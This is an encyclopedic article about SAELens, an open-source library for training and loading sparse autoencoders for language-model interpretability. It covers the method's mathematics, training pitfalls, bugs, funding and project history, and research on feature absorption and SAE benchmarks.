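# SAELens: an open-source library for sparse autoencoders and how it has been maintained

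## What a sparse autoencoder is and what the library does

SAELens is an open-source Python library for training, loading and analysing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small neural network that researchers use to split the internal activity of a larger network into parts they can try to interpret. Joseph Bloom started the library in late 2023 as a personal codebase. David Chanin is now its main developer, and it belongs to Decode Research, the organisation behind the website Neuronpedia. The library's maintainers say it is meant to help researchers train SAEs, study networks with them, and find insights that make safe AI systems easier to build.

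Most of these networks are language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. In a transformer, the standard design, every layer reads from and adds to one running vector per token, which researchers call the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, that vector has 768 numbers. Developers train the model only to predict the next token, so nobody decides what any of these numbers should stand for, and researchers have to work that out afterwards.

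### From neurons to latents

Reading a network one neuron at a time is difficult because single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, which is called polysemanticity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that this makes it unusual to find a neuron for a single concept, such as blue. Such a neuron would be strongly active whenever the word "blue" appears, quiet otherwise, and would shift the model's output towards blue things when someone turns it up. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space (a particular mixture of many neurons) and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm because only a few concepts are present at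 any one token. The hypothesis has shaped much research, but nobody has proved it.

If it is roughly right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and a program can try to learn the list. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero:

z = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from z:

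x̂ = Dz + c

Here x has d numbers and z has n, with n usually several times larger than d. Each entry of z is one latent. The encoder's matrix W has n rows and d columns, and b is a list of n offsets, one per latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder's matrix D has d rows and n columns, and column i is the direction for latent i. The encoder subtracts c, a list of d offsets, from x, and the decoder adds it back. The encoder determines which latents are active and how strongly, and the decoder adds up their directions, each multiplied by its latent's value.

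In jbloom's *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, an early release for GPT-2 Small, d = 768 and n = 24,576. W and D have about 18.9 million entries each, so with the offsets each SAE has about 37.8 million parameters. The release contains twelve such SAEs, which together have more than three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million.

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make this loss small, on average, over a large number of activation vectors:

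L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents and λ is a number the researcher chooses to set the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents low, but they use the L1 penalty instead of that number because gradient descent works by following small changes, and the number stays the same when a latent's value changes slightly.

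The substitute pulls every active latent towards zero, including those that should be large, an effect called shrinkage. It also lets the SAE lower the penalty without changing its output, by making all its latents smaller and the columns of D longer. The classic fix for this second problem is to hold each column of D at length one. Since the version 6 redesign, SAELens has instead multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its column.

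This loss does not measure whether a person can make sense of a latent. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent per token could rebuild every vector perfectly without explaining anything, because it would have a separate latent for each vector.

### L0, dead latents and the cross-entropy test

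L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. In the example, an L0 of 50 would mean that about 0.2% of the 24,576 latents are active on average. Reconstruction error is hard to interpret without L0, because an SAE can rebuild its input better by using more latents.

Some latents stop activating during training. If a latent's value before ReLU is negative for every input, its output and gradient are always zero, so training can't change it. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents were dead. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Barez and colleagues mention an activation rate below 0.01% as a possible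 definition of a dead latent, but the choice of cutoff matters because some good latents activate only slightly more often than that.

The cross-entropy test measures how well the SAE's reconstruction preserves the information the model uses to predict the next token. Cross-entropy is the model's prediction loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. The researcher runs text through the model, replaces the real activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the remaining layers run, and measures how much the loss rises.

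Researchers often report this as a percentage. They measure how much worse the model's predictions get when the activations are set to zero, then calculate what share of that damage the reconstruction avoids. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scores 98.2%, but with it in place, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. The compute comparison seems much more informative than the percentage.

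### Variants

Most later designs change how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE, the design in Gao and colleagues' paper, keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 directly and removes the L1 penalty, along with the shrinkage it causes.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. In the paper's tests, some tokens used a single latent and others used more than 80.

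A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it by directly penalizing L0, the number of nonzero latents, using an approximate gradient because L0 has no usable gradient of its own.

Matryoshka SAEs train several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones. Each dictionary must reconstruct the input using only its own latents, which pushes general concepts into the early latents and specific concepts into the later ones (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

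In *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAELens maintainers label the plain L1 and TopK designs "legacy" and the other three state of the art. They describe BatchTopK as easy to train and JumpReLU as possibly better but trickier. Bussmann and colleagues' own results on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, are also mixed. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level, but JumpReLU damaged the model's predictions less at every level except the sparsest.

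### From text to a trained SAE

A training run in SAELens starts with a model, a dataset and a hook, which is the named point in the model where activations are collected. SAELens normally runs the model with TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading or changing a language model's activations as it runs. The text usually comes from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, and SAELens can stream it during training so that the user avoids a large download. SAELens cuts the text into contexts of a fixed length (256 tokens in the tutorial), runs them through the model and keeps the activation vectors at the hook.

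Neighbouring tokens in a document have similar activations, and training on them in order can hurt the SAE. SAELens therefore shuffles activations so that each batch mixes many documents. It collects activations in a buffer, shuffles them, and uses half of them for training batches, then refills the buffer with new activations and shuffles again.

The buffer also saves space. In the example, each activation vector has 768 32-bit (4-byte) numbers, or 3,072 bytes. The GPT-2 Small release used 300 million tokens, and storing all their activations would take about 922 GB. A buffer of 500,000 tokens, the size Bloom used, takes about 1.5 GB. However, the model has to run again for every new SAE. Someone training dozens of SAEs at the same hook may prefer to compute the activations once and keep them on disk, and the library has a separate program for this. In the 2024 SAELens source code, that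 program calculates the disk space with the same multiplication.

A middle course is to store a smaller set of activations and replay it. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They held the total amount of training fixed and varied how many distinct activations the SAE saw, mostly at one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Reconstruction improved quickly and then levelled off, at which point the stored set was 8 to 64 times smaller than the full one, with negligible loss of quality. Wider SAEs needed more distinct activations. At the largest training budget, the plateau began at about 20 million for 16,000 latents and about 160 million for 128,000. They did not test GPT-2 Small, but if it behaves the same way, about 40 million activations, or 123 GB, would probably be enough for the example.

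Each training step runs a batch of activations through the SAE, computes the loss and updates the SAE's parameters. The tutorial uses batches of 4,096 activations, so training on 300 million tokens takes about 73,000 steps. Users often raise the L1 penalty gradually at the start, because a strong penalty early on causes latents to stop activating. The maintainers say a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2020, can train a decent SAE for a real language model in hours. They also warn that SAEs often train badly in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that would halve memory use, though they are not sure why.

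During training, the library logs L0, reconstruction error, the number of dead latents and the explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures). At the end it saves the weights and a settings file, and one more command uploads both to Hugging Face. The saved SAE can differ from the trained one. SAELens' *Creating Custom SAE Architectures* explains that a BatchTopK SAE is saved as a JumpReLU SAE with a fixed threshold, because otherwise its output for one sentence would depend on the other sentences in the batch.

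### Reloading, and what can go wrong

Another researcher can then load the SAE with one call, `SAE.from_pretrained`, giving the name of the release and of the SAE within it. SAELens' *Usage Guide* shows how to encode activations into latents, decode them back, or insert the SAE into the running model and observe the effect of changing a latent. An option adds the reconstruction error back in, so that the model behaves exactly as it would without the SAE until the researcher changes a latent.

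An SAE works only on the kind of activations it was trained on, and the software cannot fully check that the user has supplied them. An SAE accepts any vector of the right length. Every layer of GPT-2 Small has a residual stream of 768 numbers, so an SAE trained on layer 8 will run on activations from layer 3 without an error message, but the resulting latents will be meaningless. Mistakes are also easier to make because libraries name the same activations differently. The output of the same GPT-2 block is "blocks.1.hook_resid_post" in TransformerLens and "transformer.h.1" in Hugging Face's library.

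The scale of the activations is easier to get wrong. With one common setting, SAELens multiplies activations by a constant during training so that their average length is the square root of d, about 27.7 in the example. If a user later supplies vectors three times too long, Wx triples but the offsets b stay the same, so latents that b normally keeps at zero become active and L0 rises. If the vectors are too short, latents that should be active stay at zero. L0 doesn't reveal either error in a TopK SAE, which always reports k active latents. TransformerLens can also cause problems, because by default it processes a model's weights on loading in a way that preserves the predictions but changes the activations. The usage guide warns that this "may break your SAE" and recommends loading the model without processing. Careful publishers document such details. For example, the Hugging Face user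 dams2005 lists the layer, width and sparsity of each SAE in *olmo-3-7b-think-saes* and specifies "no runtime input normalization".

Many models are designed to take input that begins with a special start-of-text token. Later tokens can all draw on it through the model's attention mechanism, so leaving it out changes activations along the whole context. The token's own activations are also unusual. Bussmann and colleagues found that their SAE used very few latents on them, and one code sample in the usage guide leaves out the first position when it averages L0. If an SAE is trained with the token and run without it, its inputs differ from those it was trained on, but its output still looks like ordinary latents. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) record a fix on October 10, 2025 to the project's own notebooks, which had been reading the setting for this token from the wrong place.

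### Dashboards

A trained SAE is only a list of numbered directions. To learn what latent 1,000 responds to, for example, researchers build a feature dashboard, a page that shows the texts on which the latent is most active and the output words it promotes. Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts these dashboards and other interpretability tools.

Neuronpedia has a dashboard for one of the 24,576 latents in a sparse autoencoder at the input to GPT-2 Small's second layer. The words this latent promotes most are "mixes", "mixing" and "mixer", though the fragments "xual" and "creen" are also in the top ten. The latent is active on 0.014% of tokens, or about one in 7,000. This is just above the 0.01% threshold below which a latent counts as dead, but the latent would still be active about 1,400 times in 10 million tokens. The list of promoted words comes from comparing the latent's direction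 with the model's output vocabulary. This ignores everything the later layers do, so the list is a rough guide for a latent this early in the model.

Many dashboards also include a description that a language model generates from the top examples, a practice called auto-interp. On Neuronpedia, the description of another latent is "mixing or combining actions or ingredients in a recipe", and the words the latent promotes include "mixture", "blends" and "Flavoring".

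## From a personal codebase to a shared library, late 2023 to mid-2024

Joseph Bloom studied computational biology and worked for two years as a data scientist at a proteomics startup before turning to AI safety. By mid-2023 he was an independent researcher and one of two maintainers of TransformerLens. He was studying small transformers that learn from recorded sequences of moves to act in gridworlds, which are simple games on a grid of squares. He hoped that finding goals in these models would help researchers find goals in language models.

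### The first grants

The money came through Manifund, a site that gives people called regrantors a budget to award at their own discretion. In July 2023 the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch gave Bloom $25,000, half of his budget at the time. He cited Bloom's work on TransformerLens and a strong recommendation from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. His main reservation was that Bloom might learn more from mentors on an existing team.

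Accounts differ on who else funded Bloom. In a progress report on Manifund, he names "Dylan / Marcus" as the two significant funders. A 2026 Manifund fundraising post instead credits Austin Chen and Abramovitch, but in a single line that covers both a $25,000 grant to Bloom and a $2,500 grant to Neuronpedia. Chen probably funded the smaller grant, since Johnny Lin, who runs Neuronpedia, thanked him for a regrant. The transaction list on Bloom's profile shows two donations of $25,000 and six small ones, and he withdrew $51,400 in all, about twice the amount in Manifund's post. The second $25,000 presumably came from Dylan.

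Bloom's funding terms were loose. He had proposed to study gridworld models, but Abramovitch wrote that Bloom had earned the right to choose his own direction. Bloom sent both funders monthly updates and asked them before changing subject. Another funder, LightSpeed Grants, then gave him six more months of support.

### From gridworlds to SAEs

In October 2023 Bloom and Jay Bailey published a post describing how they found and altered a gridworld model's internal representation of its surroundings. Bloom then worked with Matthew Watkins on how GPT-J, an open language model, represents spelling. When they deleted a letter from the model's representation of a word, the model tended to predict later letters of the same word, an effect they hadn't been able to foresee from locating the letter.

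In his report to his funders on Manifund, Bloom wrote that neither post was popular and that he didn't feel he could claim to have moved the field much. The project had assumed that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. SAEs looked more promising, and Bloom, a former biologist, compared them to DNA sequencing. The comparison suggested a test. If a biologist sequences an organism's DNA, prints it and puts it back, the organism should survive, so a model should still work when a researcher replaces its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. But the model's predictions got worse, and he wanted to know what the SAEs were missing.

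He made the change in late 2023, around the start of the winter cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Nanda and Arthur Conmy supervised him, though he took no MATS funding. He built his training library, mats_sae_training, on several open-source ones. The early entries in its changelog cover toy models first and then language models, and one reads "basic-lm-training-currently-broken". Another early fix corrected a typo that had thrown out half of the activations.

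Bloom estimated that one SAE for GPT-2 Small could take 12 hours to train at $3 an hour, so 12 of them would cost about $400. He called this a lower bound because it left out failed settings, larger models and later analysis. He thought his computing budget of $10,000 a year might be too small by a factor of two to five.

### The GPT-2 Small release

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released the twelve SAEs on February 2, 2024, with one for the residual stream at the input to each layer. Bloom chose GPT-2 Small because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively. He trained every SAE with the same settings: an L1 weight of 0.00008, a learning rate of 0.0004, and 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in contexts of 128 tokens.

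Two pieces of advice helped him. Conmy had found that starting with a low learning rate and raising it kept more latents alive. Anthropic had recommended starting the offsets c at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This seemed to prevent dense latents, which are active on more than about 1% of tokens. Dense latents improve reconstruction a great deal, but people usually can't interpret them, and they had made some of Bloom's earlier SAEs look better than they were.

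These are his figures for six of the twelve layers. The last column is GPT-2 Small's prediction loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place, compared with about 3.3 normally.

| Layer | Explained variance | L0 | Latents alive | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 80% | 3.32 |
| 2 | 98.1% | 19 | 80% | 3.37 |
| 5 | 94.9% | 44 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 92.6% | 65 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 100% | 3.45 |
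| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

Later layers mostly needed more latents per token and still lost more of the original activation. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the model and how much from the training settings. Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that squared error grows with the square of the activations' length, while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to the length. Activations get longer in later layers, so a fixed L1 weight would encourage sparsity less there. But a commenter noted that Bloom's code divided the error by the variance of the activations, which would have the opposite effect.

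Readers received the release warmly, and nineteen later forum posts link to it. Bloom had called the reconstruction "pretty good", but one commenter replied that a rise of 0.3 in prediction loss is roughly the gap between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. That rise came from inserting one SAE, and inserting all twelve would presumably raise the loss further. The comparison is rough because the Pythia figures come from different text and a different tokenizer, but Bloom accepted the point and said he should have written "as compared to our previous results".

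Another reader, who had a separate SAE codebase, tried to reproduce the figures and got a loss of 5.95 for layer 1, where Bloom had reported 3.33. They spent several comments looking for a bug in each other's code. Logan Riggs traced the difference to context length. Bloom had tested on contexts of 128 tokens, the length he trained on, and the other reader had used longer ones. With the 128-token limit, the reader got Bloom's results.

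GPT-2 Small accepts up to 1,024 tokens and learns a separate vector for each position, so the SAEs had never been trained on activations from most of its positions. The reader's own SAEs for a Pythia model, which encodes position differently, did not break down this way. This seems a more serious limitation than the 0.3, because anyone who ran the SAEs on a long document would get bad results without a warning.

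### The ghost-gradient fault

A week before the release, Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with about 50,000 latents on a billion tokens. The new SAEs took three hours each. He attributed much of the improvement to ghost gradients, a method for reviving dead latents that Anthropic had described in January.

A dead latent gets no gradient because its value before ReLU, u, is always negative. Once a latent has been inactive for 5,000 training steps, the ghost-gradient method computes its activation a second time, using e^u instead of ReLU. The slope of e^u is always positive, so the latent gets a gradient again. An extra loss term then trains the dead latents to predict the live latents' reconstruction error.

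Bloom's code calculated e^ReLU(u) instead. When u is negative, ReLU(u) is 0 and the result is constant at e^0 = 1, so the encoder still received no gradient from the extra term. The dead latents' decoder columns could still change, but this doesn't reactivate a latent, since the encoder alone determines whether it is active.

Bloom had published the training code along with the SAEs, and a reader pointed out the error within a day. Bloom added a note to the top of the post saying that the error made the good results surprising. He also ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method at a time. He had halved the number of latents when he adopted ghost gradients, and the ablations showed that this smaller size explained why the later layers had so few dead latents. A correct version of ghost gradients reduced the number of dead latents further.

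Training on 30% of the tokens with half as many latents would explain the saving in time. If time is proportional to both, training should take about 15% as long, or three hours instead of 20. Bloom had thought that ghost gradients made the shorter run and the smaller SAE possible, but he got good SAEs while the ghost gradients weren't working. At the price he gave for the older run, about $10 for 20 hours on an A6000 graphics card, training all twelve SAEs would have cost about $18.

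Bloom later told his funders that the bug had not affected the results. That is a fair description of the SAEs and their measurements, which did not change, but his first explanation of why the SAEs took little compute to train was wrong. In his training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* (2024), Bloom also mentions "very strange oscillations" in the training curves with ghost gradients, though he doesn't connect them with the bug.

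### Making the code public

Bloom had written the library for his own research. In the README, *MATS SAE Training*, he explained that he "wasn't planning to share this codebase initially", but that others had found it useful, so he would slowly turn it into "a more serious repo". He also wrote that he had no idea whether the tests still worked. He had adapted the dashboard code, with permission, from Callum McDougall's reproduction of Anthropic's design. The repository also contained Bloom's weekly research notebooks.

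Bloom began the clean-up by adding automatic checks that run whenever someone changes the code. David Chanin's first contribution, soon after the early ghost-gradient fixes, only deleted stray files that macOS leaves in folders. He then introduced Poetry, a tool that tracks the other packages a project needs, and type checking, which catches mistakes such as passing text to a function that takes a number.

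Chanin's larger changes were to the training code, where faults were most likely to go unnoticed. According to the changelog at Safety, he split the code into smaller functions and added unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of it. Some of his tests cover a single training step, and one checks that the library correctly counts how often each latent activates. He also found that the code was ignoring some of the user's learning-rate settings. A user would have had trouble noticing this, because training would still have finished and produced an SAE.

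Other contributors included Lucy Farnik, who fixed a bug in the shuffling of activations, and Can Rager, who made the start-of-text token optional. Bloom set up a documentation site, and Chanin added a guide for contributors. After these changes, the first packaged version, which Chanin had prepared, came out on April 6, 2024, under a new name, sae_lens. Users who had previously copied the whole repository to their computers could now install the library with one command.

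Chanin also set up semantic-release, a tool that publishes a new version automatically when someone merges a change. It raises the first part of the version number when a change can break users' existing code. The release dates come from piwheels' *sae-lens*, a page on a package site for the Raspberry Pi:

| Version | Date in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 0.1.0 | April 6 |
| 1.0.0 | April 27 |
| 2.0.0 | May 10 |
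| 3.0.0 | May 28 |

The breaking change in 2.0.0 was small. According to Safety's *Sae-lens*, it renamed the batch-size settings so that each name included its unit. The old names were easy to confuse because `train_batch_size` counted tokens while `store_batch_size` counted whole contexts. Anyone with an older training script had to update the names in it.

The library had 26 releases from 0.1.0 to 3.0.0, or one every two days. Users got fixes quickly, but to repeat an experiment, a researcher had to know which version had produced it. By version 3.0.0, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) used the name SAE Lens and listed Bloom and Chanin as its two maintainers.

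### Neuronpedia drops its game

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, Lin tried to crowdsource explanations of these neurons, with a language model scoring each one, and hoped to use the results to train models to explain neurons accurately. This grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, collectibles and leaderboards. Lin's first grant lasted three months, and he also paid for servers himself.

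Because of polysemanticity, even a careful player might find no good short description of a neuron, and better game design couldn't fix that. Bloom's latents were easier to describe. Soon after the February release, Lin uploaded more than 3,000 of them for each layer and told Bloom in a comment that it was easy to find interesting ones. He labelled the set "RES-JB", for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom". Lin then wrote a program for Bloom's library to generate dashboards and prepare them for Neuronpedia. It became part of the codebase before the first packaged version.

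On March 25, 2024, *Announcing Neuronpedia* presented the site as a platform for SAE researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, had given it a year of funding. Lin worked full-time on engineering and design, and Bloom helped with overall direction. Researchers could fill in a short form to have their own SAEs hosted, and visitors could type new text to see whether a latent responded as its description suggested. Lin and Bloom called themselves "cautiously optimistic" about SAEs and hoped the site would help people find out quickly if the method turned out to be bad.

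## Wide use and growing doubts about the method, mid-2024 to mid-2025

### Decode Research and its money

By September 2024 Bloom and Lin had formed Decode Research with Curt Tigges, another SAELens author. The three worked on both Neuronpedia and SAELens, whose code was still in Bloom's personal GitHub account. But the funders they named had given to Neuronpedia. Manifund lists four that gave after its own first grant: the Long-Term Future Fund, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lin (2025) thanks the same four in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. Neither post gives amounts or mentions a grant for SAELens.

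Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom give the only funding total in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, an application to Manifund for a study of latents that activate together. They write that, via Decode Research and Neuronpedia, "projects associated with Joseph have received substantial amounts of funding (> $500K USD)". The application does not divide this sum between the Neuronpedia website and the SAELens library.

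Decode's fiscal sponsor, the nonprofit Ashgro, receives donations for both Neuronpedia and SAELens. Decode has a single donation page, titled "Decode: Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more", so gifts made there aren't earmarked for either project. The only donor shown on the page is David Chanin, who left a note praising Neuronpedia.

Decode applied on Manifund for a much narrower grant, to generate 40 million feature dashboards with auto-interp descriptions for Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who was on the Gemma Scope team, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. Decode had already made about 20% of the dashboards and planned to spend the whole grant on computing and descriptions, leaving nothing for staff or for maintaining SAELens. The two sides had agreed the amount beforehand, and it isn't in the application. By March 2025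 Neuronpedia held more than 60 million latents and other concepts from 11 models, with more than 50 million descriptions, so Decode had probably finished most of the work.

Bloom left for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, where he became model transparency lead. The date is uncertain, but he had probably left by March 2025. In a post that month, Lin credits him with Neuronpedia's change of direction in early 2024 and lists him among the outside advisers and funders he thanks. A paper from the same month still gives Decode as Bloom's affiliation, but affiliations often show where someone did the work.

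### Loading other groups' SAEs

Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* on July 31, 2024. It covered every layer and sublayer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million latents. Training the SAEs took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, about 24,000 times the 922 GB in the GPT-2 Small example.

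Hardly anyone outside a large company could have paid for this. Researchers who wanted to study Gemma 2 could now skip training, but they still had to convert Google's files into a form their own code could use. Loading had been a minor convenience when Bloom was the main publisher of SAEs, but this need made it much more important.

Loading an SAE mostly means converting it to a common format, because two groups may store the same encoder, decoder, offsets and thresholds under different names, with rows and columns swapped, and in different file formats. SAELens has a list that matches each release's name to files on Hugging Face, and a loader for each format that converts the files into a standard SAELens object. A converted Gemma Scope SAE then works with the same commands as one the user trained. The first code example in Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation loads a Gemma Scope SAE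 with about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of the 2B model, and the documentation covers training later. Users can also write a loader for another library's format, and the maintainers ask them to contribute it.

This arrangement saves every user from writing the same conversion code, but it makes the maintainers responsible for files they didn't create. A mistake in a loader could produce meaningless latents without an error message, just as using activations from the wrong layer can.

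In its announcement, Google DeepMind thanks Lin, Bloom and Tigges for help with the interactive demo on Neuronpedia but doesn't mention SAELens. Google trained the SAEs and Bloom's team helped people use them, so Manifund's later statement that Bloom used his grant to "partner with DeepMind on Gemma Scope" is easy to misread.

### Absorption

Bloom had just helped to describe a flaw in SAEs. In a comment on the application with Clarke and Bhatnagar, he compared SAEs to a microscope that researchers were still perfecting. They couldn't yet tell which parts of the picture were real and which were scratches on the lens.

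Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied latents that seem to detect the first letter of a word in *A is for Absorption* (2024). One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE is active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", where a latent that responds to that word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction contains only a small part of the "starts with S" direction, but the latent activates about five times as strongly as the main one would, so it supplies roughly the same amount of information about the letter. When the researchers set the "short" latent to zero, the model became much less sure that "short" begins with S. When they first removed the S component from the latent's direction, zeroing it had no significant effect.

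They call this feature absorption. It can happen whenever one concept implies another, because the SAE can then use one latent where a person would expect two. Suppose that a general concept is present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). In their proof, the average L1 penalty before weighting is

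0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20

which falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Training therefore favours absorption. The proof ignores the lengths of the decoder's columns, which SAELens now includes in the penalty. With them included, full absorption costs about 0.27, so the incentive is weaker but still there.

The researchers used SAELens to test this on artificial data with four known concepts and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they appeared independently, but absorption occurred when one concept appeared only together with another.

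Their main tests used Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. To see which tokens a latent should have activated on, they trained linear probes, which are classifiers that use a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. No SAE latent matched the probes at identifying first letters, and absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They then used SAELens to train SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 500 million tokens each. They found absorption in these SAEs too, which made it unlikely that Google's training method was the cause.

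The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the main latents are inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. The test also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another token. First letters are convenient to test because the right answer is known, but the same fault would matter far more in a latent used to detect deception, which could miss an arbitrary set of cases even if its dashboard looked convincing.

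### SAEBench

Most new SAE designs had gained acceptance because they reconstructed activations more accurately at a given L0. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether these designs were also better in other ways. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on the same data, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight measures. Lin, Tigges, Bloom and Chanin were among the authors, and the paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

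One measure, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses, which learns to use gender as well as profession. The researchers set the latents most related to gender to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart in a balanced set of biographies. Another measure, RAVEL, tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing the language it gives for Parisians.

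On the larger model, Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven for reconstruction when L0 was below 100, but they did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0. SAEs with more latents reconstructed activations better and had latents that were easier to describe, but in most designs they also had more absorption. Someone choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error could easily pick one that does worse on other measures.

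Some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has since weakened. In a 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had done best. A third, sparse probing, had barely separated the designs. The other two, absorption and RAVEL, are still enough to show that the SAE with the best reconstruction doesn't necessarily have the best latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives more direct evidence of this from artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

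Several of SAELens' authors worked on the benchmark, but the team trained its SAEs with another library, dictionary_learning, and the paper doesn't mention SAELens. However, the accompanying software, *SAE Bench*, can evaluate any SAE that SAELens can load.

### Other libraries and the number of users

Samuel Marks, Karvonen and Aaron Mueller wrote dictionary_learning, which suits researchers who want to compare training methods under the same conditions. The nonprofit lab EleutherAI maintains sparsify, a smaller library mainly for TopK SAEs. It works directly with Hugging Face models and, like SAELens, computes activations during training. OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai, has a library for training and visualising SAEs at larger scale.

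Each of these libraries came from a group that needed the code for its own research, which is a good reason to expect the group to maintain it for as long as the research lasts. SAELens began the same way, but by 2025 its maintainers stood out for the effort they put into supporting other people's work through tutorials, documentation and loaders. The libraries were also partly complementary, since a researcher could train an SAE with one and study it with another.

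It's hard to say how many people used SAELens. In November 2025 Decode Research's GitHub page showed about 1,000 stars and 196 forks for the library. Stars are bookmarks, and many people never run the software they star. Someone may also fork, or copy, the code just to fix a single line.

Download counts measure installations rather than users. Automated tests can reinstall a package after every change to a project, and mirror sites copy each new version, of which SAELens had many. But a whole lab might install SAELens once and use it for a year.

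Citations can miss real use of the library, as SAEBench shows, although they seem more meaningful. Databases might also count citations of the library as citations of separate works, because Chanin and colleagues credited it to three people in 2024 and the recommended citation in its documentation now adds a fourth, Anthony Duong. A citation also doesn't show whether someone trained an SAE, loaded one or only mentioned the library.

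Methods sections and dependent software are better evidence of use. SAE Bench accepts SAELens SAEs by name, and Hugging Face shows SAELens loading instructions on the pages of SAEs published by unrelated users. This shows that SAELens was a common way to load SAEs, but not what share of researchers used it.

### Steering and probing

Meanwhile, other researchers were asking whether SAEs were worth using. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released AxBench, which tests two uses of a model's internal directions: detecting a concept and steering, which means changing activations so that the model's output contains the concept. They took 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model grade the steered text on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. On a combined scale from 0 to 2, asking for the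 concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9. SAEs averaged less than 0.2, slightly below a method that steers with the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

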